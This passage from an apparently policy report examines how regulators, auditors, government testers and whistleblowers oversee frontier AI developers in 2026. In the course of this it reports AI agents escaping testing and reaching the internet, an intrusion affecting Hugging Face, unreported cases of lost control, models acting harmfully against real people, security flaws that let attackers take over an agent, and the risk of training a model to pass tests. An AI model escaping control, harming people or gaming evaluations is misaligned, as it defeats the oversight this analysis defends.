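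The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

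The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply to models under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If a court rejected this view, the AI Office could lose much of its authority over incidents like the one in July.

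The office also has to take much of what it receives on trust. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute test models, which is one way to check developers' claims. Neither is a regulator, and both have relied on developers to give them access voluntarily.

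The arrangements can give testers more than customers get. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot of a model before release, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Anthropic says it does not store outside evaluators' prompts or the model's answers. A developer that kept the prompts could train its next model to pass the test. The evaluators shared summaries of their first findings so that Anthropic could try to reproduce them.

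Confidential testing has led to at least one quick repair. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A private warning was better than publishing the flaws first, which would have helped attackers.

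That case was easy to resolve because the repair took little effort and OpenAI wanted a secure product. Neither body could block a release on its own authority, even if a test showed that the model was too dangerous. An American executive order of June 2026 asks for early government access to new models. This could give officials better evidence than they had that month, when they suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. But if officials got access only shortly before release, the developer's own staff would already be using the model.

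The British institute publishes some of its findings. In August 2026, it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organizations. The public learned of behaviour that the developers' system cards might not have covered.

### Different information for different readers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose giving different recipients different safety information, depending on what each can use.

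| Information | Government | Rival developers | Selected outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, computing power, data, current and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes, if they also contribute | Yes |
| Safeguards, security standards, failures of internal procedures | Yes | Yes, if they also contribute | Yes |

In cybersecurity, for example, only the government would learn where a company trains its models and which software flaws it has left unfixed. The government, rivals and experts would all see the full report on a theft of model weights, or evidence that a model can copy itself, but the general public would receive nothing directly. The experts would come from universities and civil society, and would need relevant knowledge and good security.

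Developers have a reason to take part because only contributors receive information. In a voluntary version, they could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they kept reporting in good faith. In a compulsory version, the law would penalize false reports and protect companies from liability for what they disclosed. Kolt and colleagues accept that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing, which is again the problem of strategic ignorance.

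The proposal is sensible about trade secrets but less convincing about competition. Rivals would learn about a model's dangerous abilities, and in some theoretical models of AI races, developers take more risks when they learn that a competitor is close behind. Removing the developer's name would help, but Kolt and colleagues concede that others might still guess it from the tests. At least three of the ten contributors worked at Google DeepMind at the time, which may help explain why the proposal keeps sensitive information from competitors and the public.

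Government bodies receiving the reports would also need technical experts, strong security, the legal power to respond, and enough independence to use that power. Few governments have all of these in one agency, and Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different reports to different agencies.

### What an auditor can see, and who pays

An auditor can compare a company's statements with its internal records, while the reader of a system card sees only the tests that the developer chose to describe. With enough access, an auditor could also see tests that the developer omitted, the original text behind a redaction, and logs showing whether safeguards were running. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for 11 months. An auditor who checked each platform could have discovered this, which was impossible from reading the system cards.

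Even a partial check can reveal widespread omissions. California alleges that OpenAI left at least 54 cases of lost control out of its public reports. If each unreported case had left a trace in the company's records, an auditor who examined a random tenth of those records would have about a 0.3% chance of missing all 54. But if there were only one unreported case, the auditor would miss it 90% of the time, even if it was catastrophic. Both figures also assume that the auditor would recognize a case on seeing it.

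The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Accounts of the law differ on whether officials will receive the full report, as National Law Review describes, or a redacted one like the public's. Officials who see only the redacted text can't judge whether the redactions are justified.

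In September 2026, California passed two laws on auditing. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The laws could make audits more trustworthy, but a framework for audits does not by itself require anyone to commission one every year.

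Companies usually hire and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one known to be lenient. Independence standards can forbid other financial ties, but they don't remove this one. The state could instead charge developers a fee and choose the auditors itself, though it would still have to find people who understand frontier models and have not recently worked for the companies that train them.

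Congress may replace the state rules before the first Illinois audit takes place. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would require independent audits and yearly reviews of safety frameworks. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours. Their duties under the bill would depend on their size.

A national audit duty would cover developers that Illinois might struggle to supervise. But if it overrode stronger state rules and federal officials enforced it weakly, the country could have less oversight than before. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. The next version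 of the bill may therefore look different.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a published statement is false, because they are at work every day, whereas an auditor visits occasionally and has to know where to look.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation or danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell officers and directors about reports at least every three months. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit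 can recover legal fees.

The main criticism concerns who qualifies for protection under the law, which covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The events of 2026 suggest that this criticism is right. An engineer who noticed agents reaching the internet during a training run might have had no formal responsibility for assessing such risks. The outside contractors who used Anthropic's models without the biological filters were presumably not its employees. SB 53 apparently did not require the July intrusion to be reported, so an OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the state about it could not simply have argued that failing to report it broke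 that law.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe breaks the law, but much of what would worry a safety researcher is legal.

The EU's channel is open to more people. Since August 2026, engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a developer have been able to write to the AI Office through a secure inbox. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that they can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. The office's separate tool for public complaints is not anonymous. For staff in the United States, anonymity may be more useful than a European legal protection, but it is easily lost when only a few people knew the reported fact.

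### Three objections to secrecy

Critics of confidential reporting worry first about *capture*, which occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. This could happen in AI because government testers need developers' cooperation, and the same small group of experts moves between companies, advisory bodies and public agencies. But there is little evidence yet that capture has distorted the testers' findings. The UK institute publicly criticized the behaviour of models from two companies whose cooperation it needs. Europe's AI Office supervised companies cooperatively before August 2026, but this is weak evidence of capture because the office could not yet enforce the rules.

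A more serious concern is that a regulator can ignore a private warning without embarrassment. The Commission first asked specifically about the escaped agents roughly three months after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face incident, and it had announced no penalty by early December. California, which apparently received no mandatory report, sued in November. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe, because California could use older laws while the Commission was applying new ones. Still, it suggests that public knowledge can be enough for a motivated official to act, and that a confidential report does not guarantee a fast response.

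Confidential reporting can still lead to changes. Chinese officials receive much of a company's filing in confidence and have reportedly made companies retrain models before launch. They can do this because the company needs their approval. CAISI had no such power over ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI wanted to fix the flaws anyway. Confidential reports seem to work best when the recipient can compel a change or the developer already wants to make one.

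The cases most strongly support the third objection, that the public can't judge a regulator whose information is secret. After the July incident, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). GovAI later reported that OpenAI had notified the EU. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI could have published its post first and still met the reporting deadline. Outsiders can't check this without knowing when the notice arrived. Virkkunen's remarks to four journalists in Lisbon were the only reason they learned that the Commission lacked an overall picture.

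In aviation, NASA reduces this problem by publishing the reports without names. People searched its database more than 332,000 times between 2006 and 2023, and journalists have used it to question official accounts of safety. Another remedy is to have an outside body review the regulator's work, as happened with New York City's hiring law. The city's regulator saw no evidence of widespread violations, and the State Comptroller could challenge that view only by looking at the same audits and testing the complaints line. A legislature could give an outside body similar access to the AI Office or to California's Office of Emergency Services.

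California's yearly public summary of incident reports may be a weaker remedy. If state officials are right that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, the first summary does not have to include it.
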